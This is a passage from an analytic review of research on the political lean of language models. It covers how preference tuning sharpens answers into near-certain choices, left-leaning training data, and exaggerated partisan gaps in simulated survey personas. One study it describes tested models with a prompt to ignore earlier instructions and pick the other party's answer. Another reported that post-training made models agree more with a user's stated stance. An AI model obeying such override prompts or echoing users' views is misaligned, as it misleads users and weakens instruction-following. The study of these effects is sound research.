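| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
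| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did, so tuning did not bring it closer to liberals. Its score fell about twice as much for very conservative people as for liberals. The score also fell more for people with low incomes. It dropped from 0.801 to 0.692 for those earning under $30,000, compared with a drop from 0.777 to 0.708 for those earning $100,000 or more.

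The model text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which probably explains much of the general drop. The growing gap between conservatives and liberals needs a further explanation.

One exception was religion, on which text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. Another was the tuned model from AI21 Labs, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as behaving much like the base models. Moderates were still its best match, but its scores did shift. AI21's j1-grande scored 0.019 lower with liberals than with very conservative people, while the tuned j1-grande-v2-beta scored 0.010 higher, a change half as large as the one between OpenAI's two models.

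Neither pair is a controlled comparison. The data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public, so other differences between davinci and text-davinci-003 may have contributed. Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande, which they count as a base model, may have had some instruction training.

### Whether the base models were balanced to begin with

Davinci scores almost the same for conservatives and liberals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this reflects the nearly even spread of answers they had found in base models on census questions, rather than political balance.

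Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Pew questions and again found that a group scored as better represented the more evenly its answers were spread. Lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whom base models had seemed to represent best, come closest to an even split within their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had singled out as poorly represented, are the furthest from an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift after tuning could also be an artefact.

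The objection holds for the base models. Their scores are not evidence that they held balanced views, or any views, so the table above does not show that tuning moved them away from neutrality. The objection is less convincing for the tuned models, because an even spread cannot explain the scores of a model that puts 99% on one option, and the free-text results from 2026 do not depend on option letters.

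Collapse could itself produce an artefact, because a very confident model tends to score better with whichever group is more united. This would favour liberals only if they were more united than conservatives on these questions, and the scores alone are not enough to rule this out. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking at how the training changes the probabilities.

### How a small preference becomes a near-certain answer

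The usual training objective, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out for several algorithms, combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Take a single question. Write p₀(a) for the starting model's probability of answer a, p(a) for the new probability, and r(a) for the reward. Training then looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / p₀(a)]

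The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the weight given to this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

p\*(a) = p₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β) over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

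β ln Z − β Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / p\*(a)]

Training cannot change the first term. The remaining sum is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when p = p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*, which multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

With two answers, Z cancels out and only the odds matter:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

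Suppose the starting model splits 55/45 between A and B, which gives odds of 1.22, and the reward model scores A one point higher. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, people prefer A in 73% of comparisons. With β = 0.2, tuning multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. The new odds are about 181 to 1, so the tuned model chooses A 99.5% of the time. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds by only 2.72, and the model chooses A 77% of the time. Smaller margins also have a large effect when β is small.

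| Reward margin for A | Comparisons in which people prefer A | A after tuning, β = 1 | A after tuning, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 67% | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 77% | 99.5% |

The starting majority offers little protection. If the one-point margin favours B instead, B rises from 45% to 99.2% with β = 0.2.

A single modest preference among raters can make a model both lean liberal and answer with near-certainty. If raters prefer the liberal answer in 73% of comparisons on most political questions, the tuned model may give that answer almost every time. The reward model still represents the other 27%, because a one-point difference in reward between the two answers corresponds to that split. The minority answer disappears when developers optimise the language model against the reward.

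*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for two answers, corresponding to β = 1, in which an answer's tuned probability is proportional to its starting probability times the share of comparisons it wins. The tuned model reproduces the raters' 73/27 split only if it starts from 50/50. If the starting model gives an answer a 1% probability, tuning raises that to less than 3%, even when raters prefer the answer in 73% of comparisons. The paper's term for the extreme case, where the minority answer vanishes, is "preference collapse".

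### Where the formula is too simple

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation on each question separately. Real training stops earlier, and because one network answers every question, changing its answers on one topic can also change its answers on others. The starting probabilities p₀ usually come from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning rather than the base model.

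Raters also usually compare whole replies rather than survey letters, and many of those replies answer requests with no political content. The reward margin between "A" and "B" on a gun question is therefore a by-product of other judgements, and its size is unknown. Only the ratio of the margin to β matters, so a β of 0.2 means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. The 99.5% figure shows how strong the effect can be and is not a forecast for any particular model.

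Direct preference optimisation trains a model towards the same distribution, p\*, and gets its formula for the reward by rearranging the equation for p\* to give r. Other recipes drop the penalty, which amounts to setting β to zero. As β approaches zero, p\* puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage without the penalty in OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The rewards at that stage came from results that a program can check, however, so they need not have favoured any political opinion.

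### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Researchers need to know what opinions are in the training data to tell whether training exaggerates them, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the data themselves in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took 200 OpinionQA questions on which the most common Democratic answer differs from the most common Republican one. They set some aside and had a language model paraphrase each of the others 25 times. Then they trained three base models of seven or eight billion parameters on 11 mixtures, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers in steps of ten percentage points. They did the same for pairs of groups that differ in education and religion.

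The agreement score is the share of Democratic answers among the model's answers that match either party's most common answer. Training amplifies an imbalance if, for example, a training mixture with 70% Democratic answers produces a score above 0.7.

This happened with every training method the team tried, on questions whose content the training covered. It also happened when the team scored the full answer distributions, so it was not caused by reading only the most likely letter. On questions the team had set aside, the answers shifted in the same direction but less, and the shift levelled off once either party supplied more than about 70% of the data.

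Supervised fine-tuning strongly amplified the imbalance even without preference tuning. Training sequences that ended in direct preference optimisation also amplified it strongly, while those that ended in group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to a question, amplified it least. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the score stayed close to the proportion in the data.

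Preference tuning on balanced data did less than supervised fine-tuning to remove a model's existing partisan lean. The team first trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different partisan leans. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture brought all of them to roughly equal agreement with the two parties. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started, and reversing a strong lean required a mixture in which a clear majority of answers came from the other party.

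The formula suggests that politically balanced feedback would preserve a lean the model already had. If the comparisons favour each side equally often, the reward margin is about zero, so the multiplier is about e⁰ = 1 and the starting odds barely change.

A model's training history also affected how easily a prompt could change its answers. When Liu and colleagues told the models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer, models that had stayed neutral through two training stages switched on 58% of the eligible questions, compared with 14% for those that had stayed Democratic and 2% for those that had stayed Republican.

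The experiment is artificial because most real training data are not survey answers. The amplification persisted when the team mixed in general tasks, but the study does not show how large it is in a commercial model.

### Opinions at each stage of ordinary training

Bhatia and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during more typical training. They asked the models 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, opposing or neutral.

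Supervised fine-tuning changed the responses early and sometimes substantially. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was near its peak within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, barely changed the neutral share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Developers use both datasets to teach general helpfulness, yet they changed the same base model's opinions in different ways.

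Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning, using a popular dataset called UltraFeedback. They conclude that it rarely changes the values set by supervised fine-tuning. They argue that this is because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express nearly the same values, so the comparisons contain little political signal. When they built comparisons between answers that expressed different values, preference tuning did change the model's stances, in ways that depended on the algorithm.

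"Rarely" seems too strong for some of their results. The standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised support for immigration by 11 points and a simplified method called SimPO raised it by 18, but direct preference optimisation raised it by only 2. On climate change, the corresponding increases in support were 20, 27 and 1 points. Ordinary preference data can evidently change opinions by a fair amount, depending on the algorithm.

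*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested four families of open models and found that, in every family, training after the base stage increased agreement with a user's stated stance. The increase was sharpest during direct preference optimisation of OLMo 3.1 32B.

### Left-leaning text in the training data

If preference tuning mostly acts on political leanings a model already has, the earlier training data are worth examining closely. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open model families and used language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

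| Training data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Four collections for training base models | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, supervised examples | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preference comparisons | 4.5 |

The base version of OLMo 3 already took the same side as the later versions on each of eight policy issues, including the welfare state, migration and environmental protection. Its stance was not statistically significant on two of the eight, and tuning made the model's stances more consistent. Because the lean was present before tuning, it is hard to argue that raters introduced it, at least in this model family.

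Across the eight issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers (0.88 on average). But the four collections of base training text correlated more closely with one another, at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training text about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation does not show what would happen if a developer changed the data. The models that did the labelling may also have had a lean of their own, although they missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones in a check against human labels.

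The supervised examples are the most lopsided of these datasets, and Bhatia and colleagues showed how quickly such examples can change a model. The main reason to doubt that the supervised examples shape a model's political opinions is that few of them are political. Only 2.6% of OLMo 3's supervised documents had a political leaning, compared with 6.0% of its main base training data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant relationship between an OLMo model's leanings on Supreme Court cases and its later training data. This is weak evidence either way, because one of the later training datasets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

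A model can also pass on a political lean through examples that have nothing to do with politics. Liu and colleagues had their partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, one of them school mathematics, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models' political answers differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination tested. Since developers often train on text that other models wrote, as with WildChat, counting the political documents in a dataset may understate its effect on a model's political opinions.

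### Raters and the pursuit of truth

The evidence that raters caused the liberal lean is that they resemble the people whose opinions the tuned models match. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT, an early tuned version of GPT-3, were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. But OpenAI's description does not include the raters' politics, and Santurkar and colleagues caution that different people may have rated the commercial models.

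Even complete information about the raters might not be enough to determine what a model learned from them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect stable preferences, because people often come up with an answer on the spot when the task demands one. In their analysis of two feedback datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. It also moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. These were not ratings of political answers, but they show that what a model learns from feedback depends on how carefully people rate as well as on what they believe.

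In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had open reward models score left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. Every ordinary reward model they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

They then removed the explicitly political statements from datasets of true and false statements and trained reward models on the rest. These models also favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models usually did so more strongly. A lean can therefore appear even if nobody expresses a political preference during this stage.

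This result does not show that left-leaning statements are truer. A reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, so training it to recognise truth may bring out associations from the pretraining text. The apolitical statements may also share subjects or a style with left-leaning writing. The result weakens the case that raters cause the lean, but it does not show whether training for truthfulness produced the lean or the pretrained model already had it.

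### Reward models that seemed to match Southerners

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found what looks like the opposite. In 2024, Elle ran seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions, and the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked low. The ranking was fairly similar across the models.

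The near-uniform objection probably explains much of the contradiction. Elle converted the scores for a question's options into an opinion distribution by raising e to each score and rescaling. This is the tuning formula with β = 1 and a starting model that spreads its answers evenly. If the scores are close together, the distribution is also nearly even and best matches groups whose answers are nearly even, such as people with low incomes. Fulay and colleagues tested which kind of statement scores higher. That comparison does not depend on how spread out the distribution is, so their result is better evidence of the political direction.

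The conversion also understates how one-sided a tuned model could become. Elle's calculation turns a half-point margin between two options into a 62/38 split, but tuning from an even start with β = 0.2 would turn it into 92/8. Elle argues that reward models that rank answers the same way would train the same language model, but under the formula the size of the margins also matters.

Elle also tested role-play, using the same three kinds of persona prompt as OpinionQA. The prompts had very small effects, between 0.06 and 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and most of the reward models matched the target group better without them.

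This could matter a good deal for role-play. Suppose that, before tuning, a model splits 70/30 between the Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning answers when it plays a Democrat, and 30/70 when it plays a Republican. Suppose also that the reward model scores the Democratic-leaning answer one point higher for both personas. Even with β = 1, tuning would change these splits to 86/14 and 54/46, so the Republican persona would choose the Democratic-leaning answer slightly more often than not. However, newer commercial reward models may take the persona into account much better, and the models' answers shift a lot when the asker is conservative, which suggests that tuning does not erase the difference between the parties.

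### Developers' rules

Companies can also set rules for how a model handles politics, through its training or its standing instructions. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) mentions Grok as a model designed to have a distinctive editorial voice, and Grok's answers did differ from other models' in several of the tests above. Yet Arya, Gab's openly conservative model, leaned left in The Washington Post's test, so a company's stated aim is evidently not enough to determine the result. Outsiders also seldom see the full rules or the data, so they cannot tell how much of a model's lean its developer intended.

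### Partisanship inside a tuned model

If tuning only reweights what a model already learned, traces of the other side's views should remain inside it. Tam looked for these traces in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the internal activity of its base and tuned versions. Meta tuned this model with supervised examples, selection of its best answers and direct preference optimisation, but did not use reinforcement learning.

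Tam had earlier used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates the parties. A text's position along this direction is its partisan score, and a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. For the new study, Tam gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured each sentence's score at the same layer in both.

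The scores ranged over 1.75 units in the base model and 0.40 in the tuned model, and their standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.070. The base model's texts took sides, though not always the same one. They described abortion access as a right and Medicare for All as a disaster. The tuned model's texts listed arguments for and against abortion access and described Medicare for All neutrally.

Tam then broke the internal activity into thousands of components and identified five that responded to recognisable political content, including attacks on Joe Biden and progressive advocacy. On the 84 prompts, these five were sometimes active in the base model but never in the tuned one. When Tam added the Biden-attack component, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally.

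The tuned model still had the partisan direction. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the tuned model's activity along this direction made the text more partisan and sometimes reversed the text's stance. Tam concludes that tuning cut the usual connection between partisan knowledge and the text without removing the knowledge.

Tam derived the direction from the tuned model, so a score in the base model may not measure partisanship, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the apparent compression may reflect other differences between the two versions. The study also covers only one small model from 2024.

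Tam also suggests that the left lean may be an artefact of forced choice, because the tuned model gave balanced answers when it could write freely. Forced choice cannot be the whole explanation, since readers and The Washington Post both found a lean in other models' free text. But it helps explain how the same training can produce careful essays and one-sided survey answers. If raters reward balance, tuning will favour replies that present both sides. A model that must choose an option from A to D cannot give such a reply, and a small difference in reward between the letters can then decide nearly every answer. In OpinionQA, the tuned models rarely chose "Refused", the only option that let them avoid taking a side, selecting it as little as 1–2% of the time.

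## Three meanings of polarised answers

Researchers have used "polarised" to describe three different results, each of which needs its own measure. In the first, a tuned model that has to choose an option from A to D often puts nearly all its probability on one of them. In the second, a model takes very liberal positions on some issues and very conservative ones on others. In the third, simulated Democrats and Republicans disagree more than real ones do.

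| Finding | What the researcher must collect | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | One opinion distribution | Probability of the likeliest answer, compared with the share of people who choose their most common answer |
| Offsetting extremes | One model's answers on many issues | Average position, together with the distance of each issue's position from the middle |
| Exaggerated partisan gap | Answers for Democratic and for Republican personas | Simulated gap divided by real gap |

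Invented cases show that any of these can occur alone. On a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative), a model that always answers 4 has collapsed without being extreme. A model that splits evenly between 1 and 2 on half the issues and between 6 and 7 on the rest has offsetting extremes without collapse. Neither case involves a partisan gap, because neither model is playing a Democrat or a Republican. If a model gives the same single answer in both roles, the gap is zero, however certain the answer. A simulator that reports 80% support among Democrats and 25% among Republicans, when the real figures are 70% and 35%, exaggerates the gap even though neither simulated party is close to unanimous.

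### A wrong gap behind a nearly correct total

An exaggerated partisan gap is easy to miss because the errors for the two parties can cancel in the overall average. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support a policy, but the figures in a silicon sample are 98% and 4%. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, overall support is 52.5% in reality and 51% in the silicon sample, although the gap between the parties has grown from 35 to 94 percentage points.

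| | Democrats | Republicans | Total | Partisan gap | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 70% | 35% | 52.5% | 35 points | 12% |
| Simulated | 98% | 4% | 51% | 94 points | 88% |

The total is off by only 1.5 points, but the gap is 2.7 times as wide as it should be. The simulation also leaves out almost nine in ten of the Republicans who support the policy.

The last column shows how well party alone predicts a person's answer. If support is coded as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance of all the answers is the total times one minus the total, which is about 0.25 in both rows. The part due to party is the square of half the gap, or 0.175² = 0.031 for real people and 0.47² = 0.221 for simulated ones. Dividing this part by the total variance gives 12% for real people and 88% for simulated ones. Party is therefore a weak guide to what a real person thinks of this policy,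 but it predicts the answer of nearly every simulated person.

The total is right only because the parties are the same size. If Democrats make up 70% of the sample, real support is 59.5% and simulated support is 69.8%, an error of about ten points. A pollster who checks a simulation against a national total could therefore approve it, then get badly wrong results for a state or age group with a different party balance.

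The total-variation distance extends the gap in points to questions with more than two options. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the parties' shares. If Democrats split 40/30/20/10 over four options and Republicans split 10/20/30/40, the distance is half of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4, so 40% of one party would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses the total-variation distance to pick the OpinionQA questions that divide the parties most.

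### Near-certain answers

The best-known case of collapse is text-davinci-003. It gave near-certain answers to OpinionQA questions, including an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues asked whether the model resembled nobody or gave some group's most common answers. For each ideological group, they built a sharpened version of the real opinion distribution, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. They compared the model with both distributions on contentious topics.

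The model's answers came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. A researcher who looked only at the most common answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well, but its answers no longer reflected the disagreement among Democrats.

That model is long obsolete, but later ones can behave similarly. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question 50 times as a given persona. For 80 of the 100 persona-question pairs, it gave the same answer in more than 90% of calls. They measure the spread of answers by their entropy, −Σ p ln p, as a share of its maximum, ln N for N options. GPT-4o averaged 9% on this measure. For comparison, a public that splits 40/30/20/10 would score 92%, and a model that splits 99/1/0/0 would score 4%.

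The model did no better when the prompt spelled out the distribution. When told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, it gave only B. It evidently used the instruction only to identify the more likely answer.

How much of this repetition is an error depends on whom the persona represents. A real person who answers the same question twice usually gives the same answer, so a persona that represents one person should too. Repetition is an error when the persona represents many people who disagree. Jang and colleagues gave each persona six attributes, such as age, education and party, and thousands of Americans can share all six but still disagree about gun laws.

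Some models from 2026 do not answer with near-certainty. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared personas with real people who had answered the same survey twice, ten days apart. It describes the models' raw answer distributions as too broad, because two answers from one persona agreed less often than a person's two answers did. Google's open model Gemma 4 had sharper distributions than Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the study had no token probabilities and only one answer per persona and question, so its data cannot show whether the model's answer distribution had collapsed.

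Collapse is the result most strongly linked to post-training. Jang and colleagues asked base models and their tuned versions to sample from five specified distributions, then measured the total-variation distance between each specified distribution and the distribution of answers.

| Model family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

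In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every training stage, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after direct preference optimisation and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Additional training alone does not explain this increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained only on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, sampled about as well as the base model. As the team gradually changed the weights of Qwen2.5 from the base version towards the tuned one and beyond, the average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95.

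These comparisons point to instruction training as a whole rather than human preferences in particular. Mistral's developers say they made the tuned version with supervised fine-tuning and without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet it deteriorated more than Llama did. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a similar result on political survey questions. Before the experiment's own training, the model gave the liberal group's position on 82% of the questions held back for testing. Supervised training on one group's answers was then enough to make the default collapse.

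Sampling from a stated distribution is a different task from answering a survey, and the base models also did it poorly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) has the same limitation. It examined how models choose a number from a range, and found that all 15 tuned models concentrated their choices more than their base versions did. In one pair, the base model gave its most likely number a probability of 0.178, while the tuned model gave a different number a probability of 0.993.

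*SimBench* (2025) provides evidence closer to opinions by comparing models' answers with human response distributions. Base models tended to be more accurate on questions where people disagreed, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agreed. Collapse would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that base models understand disagreement, because their near-even answers look accurate wherever people are divided.

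### Extreme positions that average out

A model can have a moderate score overall because its strong liberal and conservative positions on different issues cancel out. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, looked for this in 31 models. They took 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter of unspecified party and to answer in one word, such as "Support" or "Oppose". They then placed voters and models on the same liberal–conservative scale, first for all questions together and then for each of eight issue areas.

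The results for single issues varied far more than the overall scores suggested. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. Of the eight models that the researchers examined issue by issue, DeepSeek was the most conservative on government spending, Llama on abortion and Grok on climate. GPT-4o was the closest to a consistent partisan. Its answers were near those of strong Democrats on almost every issue, and usually somewhat to their left.

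Whether these models count as moderate overall depends on whom they are compared with. When the models voted on the same bills as members of Congress, most fell between the parties on the main dimension. On a second dimension, related to civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Compared with ordinary voters, the models were clearly on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The offsetting positions therefore reduce the models' liberal lean relative to voters but do not remove it.

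A moderate average can describe someone with mild views on everything, someone with no views, or someone with strong views that cancel out. According to political science research cited by Aldahoul and colleagues, most American voters are in the last group. To measure this, the researchers coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, calculated the variance of each respondent's answers, and called high variance "inconsistency".

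This measure contains less information than it seems to. Every answer squared equals 1, so for a respondent whose average answer is m,

variance = 1 − m²

The variance therefore measures only how one-sided the answers are. It is highest, at 1, when half the answers are liberal and half conservative, and falls to 0 when all are on one side. It cannot distinguish a strong view from a mild one, since every "Support" counts the same. The most common variance among voters was above 0.9, which means that more than a third of the answers were on the minority side. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, or about 18% of answers on the minority side, and the typical language model was close to that. By this measure, most language models were more consistent than most voters. But most were less consistent than the median voter on another measure, which comes from a statistical model that estimates each respondent's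 ideology and how uncertain that estimate is.

The evidence for extremeness comes from the scores on single issues and has two weaknesses of its own. First, the researchers compared a single model with the average strong Democrat or strong Republican. An average is nearly always milder than some of its members, so a real voter who gave the liberal answer to every climate question would also appear more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Second, they set the temperature to zero, so a model that assigns "Support" a 55% probability and "Oppose" 45% outputs "Support" every time, just like a model that assigns "Support" 99%.

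Collapse could make slight leanings on separate issues look like extreme positions, which would give preference tuning an indirect role. But Aldahoul and colleagues compare models with people, so their comparison does not show whether tuning a base model contributes to the offsetting extremes.

### Partisan gaps wider than the real ones

The most quoted figure on exaggerated gaps comes from an early test that its authors later removed from their main results. In April 2023, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as people of a given age, race, gender, income, education and party (*Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024). Each persona rated political and social groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers compared these ratings with those of matching respondents in the 2016 and 2020 American National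 Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey.

The difference between the ratings of Democrats and of Republicans was about 6.5 times as large for the personas as for the people. The average ratio was just under 7 when ideological, racial and religious groups were also included. But when Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt again in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, the ratings were less extreme, so they moved the earlier figures to the supplement. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) still cites the study for an inflation by "a factor of roughly seven".

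Even for the original run, the ratio is misleading. The thermometer ends at 100, so a simulated gap can be 6.5 times the real one only where the real gap is about 15 points or less. As Bisbee and colleagues point out, when a person rates both groups almost equally, even a small simulated difference produces a very large ratio. In the final analysis, which used more detailed personas, real partisans rated their own party about 55 points above the other and simulated partisans about 60, so the simulation slightly exaggerated average hostility. It also removed about half of the variation between partisans, as the standard deviation of that difference was 31 points for people and 16 for personas.

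Some exaggeration remained in every later version of the test except the one in which the persona began with "I am" instead of "You are". Bisbee and colleagues connect the exaggeration to a finding that people tend to believe others' political views are more extreme than they really are. A model that has to act as someone else may reproduce this mistaken impression.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea more directly in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. They used ten ANES questions, such as whether medical costs should be covered by a government plan (1) or private insurance (7). Self-identified Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on each scale, and respondents had also placed the two parties. The researchers asked six language models to place the parties too, up to 20 times each. Averaging the reported figures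 over the nine questions with a seven-point scale gives the following gaps for some of the models.

| Source of the positions | Average gap between the parties | Relative to the real gap |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans about themselves | 1.13 points | 1.0 |
| People about the parties | 1.52 points | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.15 points | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 3.27 points | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.70 points | 3.3 |

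The comparison with partisans' own positions is not entirely fair. The models placed "the Republican Party", whose leaders and platform may well stand to the right of its voters. The human answers also come from a survey series that goes back to 1948, whereas a model presumably describes the parties as they are today. Where people placed the parties is a better standard, because they were answering the same question as the models. GPT-4's gap between the parties is about 2.2 times as wide as the gap people reported, and Llama 2's is about 1.4 times as wide. Llama 2 did not exaggerate on every issue. It placed both parties at exactly 4 on the rights of people accused of crimes, although partisans differ by half a point.

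The proposed explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a group by the traits that set it apart. In this sense, an answer a is representative of Republicans if the ratio P(a | Republican) / P(a | Democrat) is high, even if few Republicans give it. On defence spending, the most common answer among Republicans was 4, the middle of the scale, but the most representative was 6, which they gave 2.4 times as often as Democrats did. GPT-3.5 placed the party two points to the right of the average Republican on this question. On the general liberal–conservative scale, where 6 was both the most common and the most representative answer, its placement was only 0.9 points too far right. Jeoung and colleagues report the same pattern in the other models they compared on these two questions, though two questions are weak evidence for a general rule.

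This exaggeration does not depend on how much a model's answers vary. When Jeoung and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 0 to 2, its answers went from identical to somewhat varied, but on average it still placed Democrats about 1.4 to 1.5 points too far left and Republicans about half a point too far right.

The best figures for models of late 2026 come from the study by Bang, Kim and Min. They gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had it answer as those people, so the human and model figures both describe individuals rather than parties. The table shows the results for a 14-question survey of 622 people on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. A value of 1 would match the human sample.

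| Model | Partisan gap | Standard deviation within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Qwen and Gemma exaggerated the gap by almost the same amount, but Qwen kept most of the variety within each party while Gemma lost nearly half. So the gap can be wide even when answers within each party vary. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, did worst on every measure. It also answered all 14 questions in a single call, which may have made each persona's answers more consistent with one another. Across all three surveys Bang and colleagues used, the gaps were 1.4 to 2.2 times the real ones.

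The same study found that personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Aldahoul and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but their prompt named no party. A model playing an unspecified voter can mix liberal and conservative answers, whereas a model given a party tends to follow the party line on everything. Adjusting the answers so that the totals for each question were correct did not remove the excess correlation. On the survey in the table, the correlations were still 1.5 times as strong as people's for Qwen and 2.4 times as strong for Gemma.

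Preference tuning could widen partisan gaps through collapse, but it does not have to. Suppose true support for a policy is 70% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans, and a simulator's training sharpens each party's answers by raising the odds of support to the power 4.6. Support becomes 98% among Democrats and about 5% among Republicans, close to the example at the start. But if 90% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans support a policy, the same sharpening takes both above 99%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to less than one. Sharpening widens the gap when the parties' majorities disagree, and eventually closes it when they agree. A collapsed model may also ignore the persona altogether. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites several studies in which tuned models gave much the same output whatever identity the prompt assigned.

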